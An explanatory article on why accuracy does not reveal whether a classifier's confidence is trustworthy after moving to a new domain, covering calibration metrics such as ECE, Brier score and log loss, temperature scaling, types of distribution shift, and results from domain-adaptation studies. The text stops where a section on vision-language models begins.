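# Calibration of models moved to a new domain: why accuracy does not show whether their confidence can be trusted

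## What does it mean to trust a model's confidence in a new domain?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays into "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung", or emails into spam or not spam. Neural network classifiers usually attach a probability to each answer, and people use those probabilities to decide when to act on an answer and when to check it themselves. Calibration is agreement between the stated probability and how often the answers are right. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with probability 0.8 are right.

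Engineers can easily check a classifier's calibration on data that resemble its training data. This gets hard when the classifier moves from the source domain, which supplied the labelled training data, to the target domain, where people will use it. Labels are usually missing in the target domain because someone with the right expertise would have to label each case, which is often the work the classifier is meant to save.

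A move between hospitals is the standard example. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two common image networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a collection that a Stanford group released. They then ran the networks on 1,835 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital system. One task was to spot pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The study scores this by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random X-ray without it. ResNet-50 fell from 0.914 at home to 0.836 at the new hospital, and DenseNet-121 from 0.935 to 0.810. (The home figures rest on only 202 images, so the true drop could be a good deal smaller or larger.)

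AUC depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged. A doctor at the second hospital would want to know that ResNet-50's average confidence was 0.83 when it was wrong about pneumothorax there, which AUC does not show.

Zhang and colleagues moved their models unchanged. Engineers often adapt a model to the new domain first, and the methods available depend on their data. In unsupervised domain adaptation, they have labelled source data and unlabelled target data, which here would mean Stanford's X-rays with diagnoses and the second hospital's X-rays without. Penso (2025) describes two common strategies in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*. Adversarial training adjusts the model until a second network cannot identify which domain an image came from using the model's internal features. Self-training trains the model on its own predictions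 for target images as if they were true labels (pseudo-labels).

Source-free adaptation uses a trained source model and unlabelled target images, but no source data. A hospital's partners are in this position when the hospital may share a model but not its patients' records. *Propensity-driven Uncertainty Learning for Sample Exploration in Source-Free Active Domain Adaptation* (2025) lists pseudo-labels among the usual tools, along with entropy minimisation, which trains the model towards probabilities near 0 and 1. With or without source data, the engineers have no target labels, so they cannot measure how often the adapted model is right, either overall or when its confidence is 0.9.

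### Calibration belongs to a model and a domain together

For each input a neural network computes one raw score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The prediction is the class with the largest probability. Confidence is that largest probability, and accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

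P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

The left side is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly, among all those on which its confidence is c. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

The share in the formula is always a share of some population, so calibration depends on which population is measured. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) defines a forecaster as well calibrated "with respect to a distribution". A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it names the population the evidence came from, such as Stanford's patients.

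Calibration alone does not make a model useful, either. Park and colleagues point to a forecaster that ignores its input and always gives the base rate of each label. It is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone. (Move it to a hospital with a different rate of disease and it loses the calibration as well.)

Researchers usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and plot each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, such as confidence of 0.9 on answers that are right 70% of the time, and a point above it indicates underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions fall into each bin, so a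 large gap may reflect only a handful of cases. Drawing the diagram also requires labels.

In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) built an artificial two-class problem to show that a classifier calibrated in one domain can be miscalibrated in another. They calibrated a classifier on source data, then examined the points it gave a 70–80% chance of being positive. In the source domain, 70–80% of these points were positive, but in the target domain nearly all of them were. The classifier had become underconfident in that range, so moving a model to a new domain does not always make it overconfident.

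### Two classifiers that are right 70% of the time

In medical imaging, Penso writes, images with low-confidence predictions go to a physician for review. Suppose a clinic follows such a rule: a radiologist reads every X-ray on which the classifier's confidence is below 0.80, and the clinic accepts the other answers automatically. It can choose between two classifiers, and on 1,000 X-rays each of them gets 700 right. (The numbers are invented.)

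Classifier A has confidence 0.90 on 500 X-rays and gets 440 of them right. It has confidence 0.54 on the other 500 and gets 260 right. Its average confidence is 0.72. Classifier B has confidence 0.97 on 900 X-rays and gets 645 of them right. It has confidence 0.77 on 100 and gets 55 right. Its average confidence is 0.95.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 0.72 | 0.95 |
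| X-rays that the radiologist reads | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong answers among those | 240 | 45 |
| Wrong answers that nobody reviews | 60 | 255 |

The two models are equally accurate, but under the referral rule A sends four-fifths of its mistakes to the radiologist, while 255 of B's 300 go unreviewed. Anyone who trusted B's confidence of 0.97 would have expected about 27 unreviewed mistakes, 3% of 900. A is slightly overconfident too, with 60 unreviewed mistakes instead of the 50 implied by its confidence of 0.90, but a clinic can plan for an error of that size.

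With these numbers, raising the threshold for B above 0.97 would send every X-ray to the radiologist. If a classifier's confidence varied more, a higher threshold could send only some of them, but the clinic would still need labelled cases from its own patients to set it.

Average confidence is only a rough guide, though. Suppose A were right on all 500 X-rays at 0.90 confidence and on 200 of the 500 at 0.54. Its accuracy would still be 70% and its average confidence 0.72, but it would be right on only 40% of the second group, which is worse than a coin toss.

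### Temperature scaling, and why it needs labels

Overconfidence like B's often has a simple remedy, provided that labels exist. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a single positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. With raw scores z₁ to z_K for K classes,

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)].

Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a positive number T before converting them to probabilities. If three classes have scores 4, 1 and 0, then at T = 1 the exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1, and the top class gets a probability of 54.60 / 58.32 = 0.94. At T = 2 the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and the top class gets 7.39 / 10.04 = 0.74. A temperature below 1 raises the top probability instead, to above 0.99 at T = 0.5. Dividing by a positive number cannot change the order of the scores,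 so the prediction and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes the prediction.

To choose T, engineers take labelled examples that the network has not trained on and find the value that minimises the log loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the true class). Calculating this loss requires knowing the true class of each example. Suppose 100 X-rays all produce the scores 4, 1 and 0. If the top class is correct for 94 of them, T should stay near 1. If it is correct for only 74, and the other two classes share the rest roughly as the scaled probabilities predict, T should be near 2. Because the scores are identical in both cases, the model's output alone can't show which value of T is right.

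Letting the model supply the missing labels does not get around this. If its own predictions serve as the labels, it makes no mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro show that the log loss then keeps falling as the temperature T falls, so the best T is in effect zero and every confidence goes to 1. If the labels are instead drawn at random from the model's own probabilities, the best T is on average 1, which leaves the confidences unchanged. Mattei and Loureiro also describe a looser method, from Clarté and colleagues, that picks the T at which average confidence equals accuracy. This method requires only the accuracy, not a label for each case, but people ordinarily need labels to measure accuracy.

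The obvious workaround, source-fitted calibration, is to fit the temperature T on the source domain, where there are labels, and reuse it in the new domain. Zhang and colleagues tried this with their 202 labelled images from CheXpert. For two networks and two diseases, the fitted temperatures were all between 0.75 and 0.82, which suggests the networks were underconfident on the source data, so the scaling raised their confidence. At the new hospital, the average gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed, but confidence on wrong answers rose in all four cases. For ResNet-50 on pneumothorax, it rose from 0.83 to 0.86.

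Zhang and colleagues emphasize that rise, perhaps too much. With only two possible answers, any temperature T below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong, so the fitted temperatures guaranteed the rise. The more informative result is that a correction fitted at one hospital produced no clear improvement at another.

### Three ways in which a domain can change

How much source labels can help depends on what has changed between the domains. We write p for probabilities in the source domain, q for probabilities in the target domain, x for the image and y for the diagnosis.

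Under covariate shift, the images change in frequency, but the chance of each diagnosis given the image stays the same. In symbols, p(x) ≠ q(x) and p(y | x) = q(y | x). Park and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with different patient populations. This shift can hurt calibration when a model's confidence is right only on average. Suppose that half the X-rays with confidence 0.80 at the first hospital are sharp and half are blurred, and that the model is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 70% of the blurred ones. It is right on 80% overall, so it is calibrated there. At a hospital where 90% of these X-rays are blurred, the model is right on 72% of them, but its confidence is still 0.80. Pampari and Ermon note that a classifier that had learned the true relationship between x and y would be calibrated in both domains.

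Label shift is a change in how common the diagnoses are, while the images within each diagnosis look the same (p(y) ≠ q(y) and p(x | y) = q(x | y)). Suppose 20% of patients have the disease in the source hospital and 5% in the target hospital. In the source hospital, the odds of disease before anyone looks at an X-ray are 1 to 4. If the correct probability after seeing the X-ray is 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, the image has multiplied the odds by 16. In the target hospital, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the same image raises them to 16 to 19, which is a probability of 0.46, and a confidence of 0.80 is far too high.

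Conditional shift means that the probability of each label given the input changes: p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x). Label shift changes this probability too, but the new class frequencies determine by how much. The term "conditional shift" is useful for cases where no such rule exists, and the clearest example is a difference in labelling habits. CheXpert has a label for "uncertain", and Zhang and colleagues, following the advice of the dataset's makers, counted uncertain cases as positive in training. If another hospital labels the same ambiguous X-rays as negative, the correct labels differ for identical images, and no number of unlabelled X-rays would reveal the difference. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of change "concept shift".

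Moving a model to a new domain in practice seldom involves only one kind of change. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, use the same two X-ray collections and list simultaneous differences in scanner, disease prevalence and patient population. *MVC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical models that handle images and text together, mentions differences in cameras between eye clinics and in stains between pathology laboratories. It warns that such changes may worsen calibration while leaving accuracy intact.

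### From rain forecasts to adapted networks

Weather forecasters faced this problem long before deep learning. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. The forecasts bore some relation to the rain, but it rained no more than half the time in any probability band, even the one from 0.80 upwards. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale, which amounts to recalibration.

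Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* states the standard for probability forecasters in the form still in use: of the events given a 30 percent probability, 30 percent should happen in the long run. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) tested 14 of its forecasters in St. Louis over one winter and collected 771 sets of forecasts. The forecasters' probabilities of rain at a given point were quite reliable, but their probabilities of rain somewhere in the area, which they did not normally forecast, were considerably too low. It seems that human calibration can also fail when the task changes slightly.

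Poor calibration in neural networks became a prominent concern in 2017. Work from 2005 had found that networks gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks, but Guo and colleagues found that the deeper networks of 2017 did not. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, mostly because it was overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the gap to 1.3 points.

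Later studies have changed that picture. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer image networks were underconfident on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, both on familiar data and after a shift.

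Guo and colleagues had assumed that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. In 2020, Park and colleagues, Pampari and Ermon, and Wang, Long and colleagues each dropped that assumption for models adapted without target labels. Wang and colleagues reported in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* that adaptation raised accuracy but worsened calibration. All three groups instead assumed covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the probability of each label given an input does not. Wang and colleagues preferred it to label shift because it seemed more natural for recognition tasks. None of the three methods covers a difference in labelling habits between two hospitals.

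## Which measures show whether the probabilities are right?

To compare dozens of models, researchers usually summarize each reliability diagram as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average distance between the diagram's points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions each point represents. The 16.5-point gap that Guo and colleagues found in their 110-layer network was an ECE. Like the diagram, every measure in this section requires labels.

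### Expected calibration error

Sort n predictions into bins by confidence. For bin m, write n_m for the number of predictions, conf(m) for their average confidence and acc(m) for the share that are right. Then

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|, summed over all bins.

Here is the calculation for 200 invented predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
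|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 40 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08. The model is underconfident below 0.8 and overconfident above it, but these errors don't cancel because ECE adds their absolute values. Comparing the model's average confidence (0.79) with its accuracy (0.76) would give an error of only 0.03, because the errors partly cancel in the averages.

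### Three models that are right 70% of the time

Suppose three models, unrelated to the clinic's classifiers in the first section, each get 70% of their answers right. Model A always has confidence 0.7, and Model B always has confidence 0.95. Model C has confidence 0.9 on 60% of cases and is right on 90% of those. It has confidence 0.4 on the rest and is right on 40% of them. A top confidence of 0.4 is possible only with three or more classes.

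B has an ECE of 0.25. A and C both have an ECE of 0, but C is much more useful because a doctor could accept its answers with confidence 0.9 and check those with confidence 0.4. A's confidence doesn't help the doctor choose which cases to check first.

The Brier score and the log loss do distinguish A from C. Let s be the confidence, and let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score is the average of (s − y)². For A it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and for B it is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27. For C, the average is 0.09 over the answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.24 over those with confidence 0.4, so the score is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.15. The log loss is the average, over all answers, of −ln s when the answer is right and −ln(1 − s) when it is wrong. It is about 0.61 for A, 0.93 for B and 0.46 for C. Lower is better on both scores, so C is the best of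 the three on both and B the worst.

These versions score only whether the top answer is right. Many papers instead score the probabilities of all classes. With two classes, this makes the Brier score exactly twice as large, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules: a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the model reports s, the expected Brier score is 0.21 + (s − 0.7)². Lower is better, and this is lowest at s = 0.7. Some other scores are not proper, such as the absolute error |s − y|, where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4s, so the model would do best by reporting 1 instead of 0.7.

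Proper scores can also be read as penalties for wrong decisions. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) builds on an older result that a proper score for yes-or-no outcomes is a weighted sum of the penalties at every possible decision threshold. Suppose a clinic accepts an answer only if its confidence is above t, with a penalty of t for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t for rejecting a right one. Averaging this penalty evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives half the Brier score. The log loss weights each threshold by 1/[t(1 − t)], so thresholds near 0 and 1 count far more. A wrong answer has a log loss of 6.9 at confidence 0.999 and an infinite log loss at confidence 1, while its Brier score is never more than 1.

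### Splitting the Brier score in two

The Brier score separates A from C because it contains a term that the ECE leaves out. Group the answers by confidence, and let c be the share of right answers in the group with confidence s. (For model B, s is 0.95 and c is 0.7.) For each answer,

s − y = (s − c) + (c − y).

Square both sides and average within the group. The cross term, 2(s − c)(c − y), averages to zero, because s − c is the same for the whole group and c − y averages to zero within it. The average of (c − y)² is c(1 − c), the usual variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Averaging over all groups then gives

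Brier score = average of (s − c)² + average of c(1 − c).

The first term is the squared calibration error, which is zero for a calibrated model. The second term is the refinement error, which is small when the model's confidence sorts the cases into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Squared calibration error | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |
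| Refinement error | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2725 | 0.15 |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.46 |

Park and colleagues use the same split for many classes, but write the second term as 1 minus "sharpness", which grows as the observed frequencies approach 0 or 1. The log loss also splits this way, as does every proper score, according to a 2009 proof cited in *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026). B's log loss of 0.93 is the sum of 0.32 for miscalibration and a second term of 0.61, which is the same for A.

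Refinement error can include loss that another model could avoid. If A and C give the same answers to the same images, at least 0.06 of A's refinement error comes from information in the images that A's constant confidence does not reflect. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates this loss from miscalibration and points out that calibration curves cannot show the loss.

Since the refinement error is never negative, the Brier score is an upper bound on the squared calibration error, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes. The bound is close to the true value only when accuracy is high. Model C has a Brier score of 0.15, but its squared calibration error is 0.

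### How bins distort the ECE

In real data, hardly any two predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers can't observe c directly. Instead, they group predictions into bins of similar confidence, which introduces two errors that bias the estimate in opposite directions.

Errors in confidence can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model is right on 97 of 100 answers at confidence 0.82 and on 73 of 100 at confidence 0.88. Each group is off by 0.15. If both groups fall in one bin, the average confidence and the share of right answers are both 0.85, so the measured gap is zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data the binned error is never larger than the true error, and that for any choice of bins there are cases in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also recalibrated a real network, which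 was 64.3% accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the measured error was about 0.02. Using finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice that.

Chance, by contrast, raises the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model has 10 predictions in a bin, all at confidence 0.8, it will often get 7 or 9 right instead of 8, and sometimes 6 or 10. The average gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.10, all of it due to chance. Because the ECE takes absolute values, these gaps don't cancel out across bins. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, the average gap falls to 0.01.

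In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model with the same spread of confidences as a real image network. They ran the simulation a million times, each time drawing 200 predictions and sorting them into 15 bins of equal width. The ECE was systematically well above zero, and they suggest reading the E in ECE as "estimated". A sample of 200 is realistic, since the labelled Stanford set in the X-ray study had 202 images.

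Using more bins reduces cancellation within each bin but makes the estimate noisier. Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins with the least bias grew with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived upper bounds on the bias and used them to calculate an optimal number of bins. The common default of 15 bins has no such justification.

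An error of a few hundredths is too small to overturn the finding that a network is overconfident by 16 points, but it can easily change which of two recalibration methods appears better. Roelofs and colleagues fitted smooth curves for ten image networks to work out which of three recalibration methods was really the best for each. Ranking the methods by the standard ECE gave the same answer for only three networks, while ranking them by their own estimator, described below, gave it for seven.

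### Better estimators

The easiest improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of predictions. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* that equal-width bins are often nearly empty because trained networks spread their confidence unevenly. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tried. Their own method, ECE-sweep, also chooses the number of bins, by adding equal-mass bins for as long as the share of right answers rises from each bin to the next.

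A debiased estimator estimates how much of the ECE is noise and subtracts it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a version by Kumar and colleagues. It redraws each bin's share of correct answers many times from a normal distribution centered on the observed share, with the variance expected for a bin of that size, and uses the redrawn values to estimate the bias. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, debiasing worked better for perfectly calibrated models and ECE-sweep worked better for miscalibrated ones, but someone choosing between them does not yet know which kind of model they have.

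Kernel estimators use a weighted average instead of bins. To estimate the share of right answers at confidence 0.83, they average over all predictions and give more weight to those close to 0.83. The result is smooth, so engineers can use it as a training objective. But someone still has to choose the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) describes these estimators as highly sensitive to that choice.

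A model's calibration error equals how much its loss would fall with perfect recalibration. V-ECE, the estimator from Berta and colleagues, estimates this by fitting a recalibration map on part of the labelled data and measuring how much the loss falls on the rest. No fitted map is perfect, so the estimate is too low on average.

The same study compared 17 estimators on 176 two-class models. It kept the predictions of real classifiers but replaced the true labels with labels drawn from a known calibration curve, so that the true calibration error would be known. Most of the estimators fitted to the same data they were evaluating overestimated the error in 69–98% of trials, while the V-ECE variants did so in 13–34%. However, the old ECE with 15 equal-mass bins estimated the error about as accurately as the default V-ECE. With more than two classes, where the target was the error of the whole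 list of probabilities, V-ECE was clearly the best of the five estimators tested. The only established method among those five, a kernel estimator, gave too high an estimate in 99% of trials.

These two-class models were mostly well calibrated, with a median true calibration error of 0.012. A model in an unfamiliar domain may have an error ten times as large, and the estimators could rank differently there.

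### Top-label, class-wise and canonical calibration

The measures so far test top-label calibration, which is whether the confidence in the top answer is right. This is the weakest of three standards, and Kumar and colleagues give an example in which it is not enough. A diagnosis system reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of one of many other conditions. Suppose 50% of patients with this report have a benign tumour, 30% have the aggressive cancer and 20% have something else. The top-label error is zero even though the cancer is three times as common as the system reported.

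Class-wise calibration would catch this. It requires, for every class k, that

P(true class is k | probability given to k = p) = p.

The class-wise error is the average of a gap like the ECE's, calculated separately for each class. Canonical calibration is even stricter, because it requires that among all cases given the same full list of probabilities, each class occurs as often as its listed probability. A model can have class-wise calibration without canonical calibration, because the class-wise check pools everyone given a 10% chance of aggressive cancer, whatever the system reported about the other conditions, and errors in different subgroups can cancel.

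Canonical calibration is the hardest to estimate because, with many classes, almost no two cases have similar lists of probabilities. The choice of standard can also change which method performs better. Kumar and colleagues mention work that compared temperature scaling with vector scaling, a related method with separate parameters for each class. Temperature scaling did better on top-label calibration but worse on class-wise calibration.

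In domain adaptation, "ECE" nearly always means the top-label error. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) lists five earlier methods for calibration under covariate shift, all of which deal only with top-label calibration. The paper reports all three errors for a large image network calibrated on ImageNet photographs and then tested on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. The top-label error rose from 1.47% to 55.8%, the class-wise error from 0.93% to 12.7% and the canonical error from 0.86% to 12.3%. The three errors have different formulas and estimators, so each figure is comparable only with others of its own kind. This is why the canonical error can be the smallest even though canonical calibration is the strictest standard.

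### Why ranking measures miss the problem

AUC, the ranking measure from the X-ray study, is also called AUROC. Researchers also apply it to confidence, where it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), a study of language models that grade answers, includes a short proof that applying a strictly increasing map to the confidences cannot change the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is an average over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and each pair's contribution depends only on which answer has the higher confidence or whether they tie. A strictly increasing map preserves both the order and the ties, so the average stays the same in any domain.

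Model C has an AUROC of 0.79. Raising its confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 and from 0.4 to 0.90 leaves the AUROC unchanged but increases the ECE from 0 to 0.25, as bad as model B's. Models A and B both have an AUROC of 0.5 because their confidence never varies, so only ECE distinguishes them. A and the original C both have an ECE of 0, so AUROC is needed to tell them apart.

For a two-class model, temperature scaling is a strictly increasing map of confidence, so it leaves the AUROC of confidence unchanged. With more classes, it can change the AUROC a little, because two inputs with the same top probability may divide the rest differently among the other classes. Changing the temperature can then change their top probabilities by different amounts.

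### Which measure should a method optimise?

In 2020, Wang and colleagues chose ECE for TransCal, their method for recalibrating adapted models. They objected that the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration and responds too little to the probabilities of rare events. They also thought that log loss could overemphasise very small probabilities. They acknowledged that ECE is not a proper score but saw little danger in that, because temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes and so doesn't affect accuracy.

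This defence is fair for temperature scaling. Turning model C into model A would mean lowering 0.9 and raising 0.4, but any given temperature moves all confidences in the same direction. More flexible methods, such as histogram binning, can do both. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the share of right answers in its bin, so with a single bin it turns any model that is 70% accurate into model A, with an ECE near zero.

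In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of this in practice when they compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, without a change of domain. Binning methods ranked well on ECE but worsened the Brier score overall. They therefore rank methods by improvement in the Brier score and keep ECE as a diagnostic. (Michael Jordan is an author of both this study and the TransCal paper.) Afrin and Shihab also put the Brier score and log loss first, so that a constant forecast cannot look strong just by matching the base rate.

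The *CalArena* study also answers the complaint that the Brier score mixes calibration error with refinement error. Adjusting a fixed model's probabilities adds no information, so it can never reduce refinement error. If the Brier score falls, calibration must have improved. This argument seems right, and it seems to undercut the case for ECE in TransCal, where the model is also fixed. However, the Brier score over all classes rewards canonical calibration, so a user who cares only about the top answer might rank the methods differently.

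The total Brier score is the safer guide for choosing between two ways to recalibrate the same adapted model on the same domain. But adaptation changes the model, and the total can then improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose that before adaptation a model is right on 60% of target cases and always has confidence 0.6. Its Brier score is 0.24 and it is perfectly calibrated. After adaptation it is right on 70% and always has confidence 0.85. The Brier score has improved to 0.23, while the ECE has risen from 0 to 0.15. Wang and colleagues' complaint is justified here, because the gain in accuracy hides the loss of calibration. Checking whether adaptation damaged a model's calibration therefore requires the ECE or the calibration term of the Brier score, alongside the total.

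## Are more accurate adapted models better calibrated?

In 2020, Wang and colleagues compared accuracy and ECE for models adapted without target labels and concluded that these models gain accuracy "at the expense of well-calibrated probabilities". Most later evidence supports the claim that adaptation usually makes a model more accurate but worse calibrated than it was before. The phrase also implies a trade-off, in which the more accurate of two adapted models should be the worse calibrated one, but later evidence does not support this.

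### The 2020 result

Wang and colleagues found that adapted models were more accurate in the target domain than an unadapted one but had a higher ECE. They used Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles: art, clip art, product photos and ordinary photographs. Any style can be the source and any other the target, which makes 12 transfers. They trained a ResNet-50 on labelled source pictures alone, then trained the same network with several adaptation methods, and measured accuracy and ECE in the target domain. The result was the same when they added four more methods, four transfers between photo collections in the smaller Office-31 dataset, and a transfer from ImageNet photographs to sketches.

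MDD, the newest and most accurate method in Wang and colleagues' main comparison, was better calibrated than CDAN and MCD. In their tables, its ECE before recalibration averaged 23.0% over the 12 transfers, compared with 27.9% for CDAN and 28.8% for MCD. These figures don't fit their description of ECE as growing with accuracy up to MDD. A reviewer of their paper had called the "at the expense of" wording ambiguous and asked to see the unadapted model's calibration in the main results.

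Pampari and Ermon reported a smaller example in the same year. They used CDAN to adapt LeNet-5, a small network, from one set of handwritten digits (MNIST) to another (USPS). The adapted network classified 70% of the USPS digits correctly, with an ECE of 20.6%. When they adapted from USPS to MNIST instead, the ECE was 30.9%. They did not compare these networks with unadapted ones, so the results show that an adapted model can be badly calibrated, but not that adaptation caused the poor calibration.

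They add that their models, which were between 30% and 97% accurate, all remained uncalibrated. That seems too strong, because on Office-Home their CDAN model had an ECE of only 2.1% when it moved from product photos to ordinary photographs, and 2.7% in the other direction.

### Six methods on the same images

The results in *Pseudo-Calibration* (2024) provide a better test of whether higher accuracy comes with worse calibration. Hu, Liang and colleagues used six adaptation methods to train models on Office-Home and on 126 classes from DomainNet, a larger collection of photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. They used a ResNet-50 for Office-Home and a ResNet-34 for DomainNet. The table gives accuracy and ECE before recalibration, averaged over five runs.

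| Method | How it adapts | Office-Home accuracy | Office-Home ECE | DomainNet accuracy | DomainNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNM | Extra training penalty | 68.7% | 26.8% | 61.6% | 24.3% |
| ATDOC | Self-training | 68.3% | 11.8% | 60.9% | 8.2% |
| SAFN | Extra training penalty | 66.7% | 17.4% | 55.4% | 16.0% |
| CDAN | Adversarial training | 64.3% | 14.6% | 58.3% | 10.0% |
| MCC | Extra training penalty | 63.7% | 14.8% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
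| MCD | Adversarial training | 61.5% | 16.9% | 55.0% | 8.4% |

BNM and ATDOC are the two most accurate methods on both datasets, but BNM is the worst calibrated and ATDOC is the best. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick BNM, which is less than one percentage point more accurate than ATDOC but has more than twice its calibration error.

The other methods show no clear trend either. On DomainNet, ATDOC is more accurate and better calibrated than SAFN, but MCD is 6 points less accurate than ATDOC and almost equally well calibrated. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six methods, the more accurate method is also better calibrated in 7 pairs on Office-Home and 6 on DomainNet, which is about what would be expected by chance.

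Hu and colleagues report no results for an unadapted model, so we cannot tell from their figures whether adaptation damaged calibration. The six methods are also within about 7 points of each other in accuracy, and a relationship between accuracy and calibration might appear over a wider range.

One of their experiments supports the idea of a trade-off. They tracked a single ATDOC model during training as it adapted from art to clip art. Between steps 50 and 1,000, its accuracy rose from 37% to 49%, and its ECE rose from 11.7% to 22.3%. But in the first ten steps, accuracy rose from 2% to 11% while ECE fell from 21.5% to 7.7%, so accuracy and calibration can also improve together in the same model.

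### Easier and harder target domains

When the method stays the same and the target domain changes, higher accuracy does go with better calibration in these results. For all six methods on both datasets, ranking the four target domains from most to least accurate also ranks them from lowest to highest ECE. For example, ATDOC has an accuracy of 78% and an ECE of 6.1% on Office-Home's ordinary photographs, but an accuracy of 52% and an ECE of 22.4% on its clip art.

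If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, BNM's average confidence is about 96% on ordinary photographs and 94% on clip art, while its accuracy drops from 79% to 54%. ATDOC's average confidence falls further, from about 84% to 75%, but still much less than its accuracy, which also drops by 25 points.

A method is probably better calibrated in domains where it is more accurate. But engineers choosing an adaptation method usually compare different methods in the same domain, and there accuracy is almost useless for predicting which method is better calibrated.

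### Vision-language models

More recent work studies vision-language models such as CLIP, which is trained on images paired with captions. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no labelled examples of the new task. Test-time adaptation adjusts the model or its predictions using the unlabelled images it receives in use.

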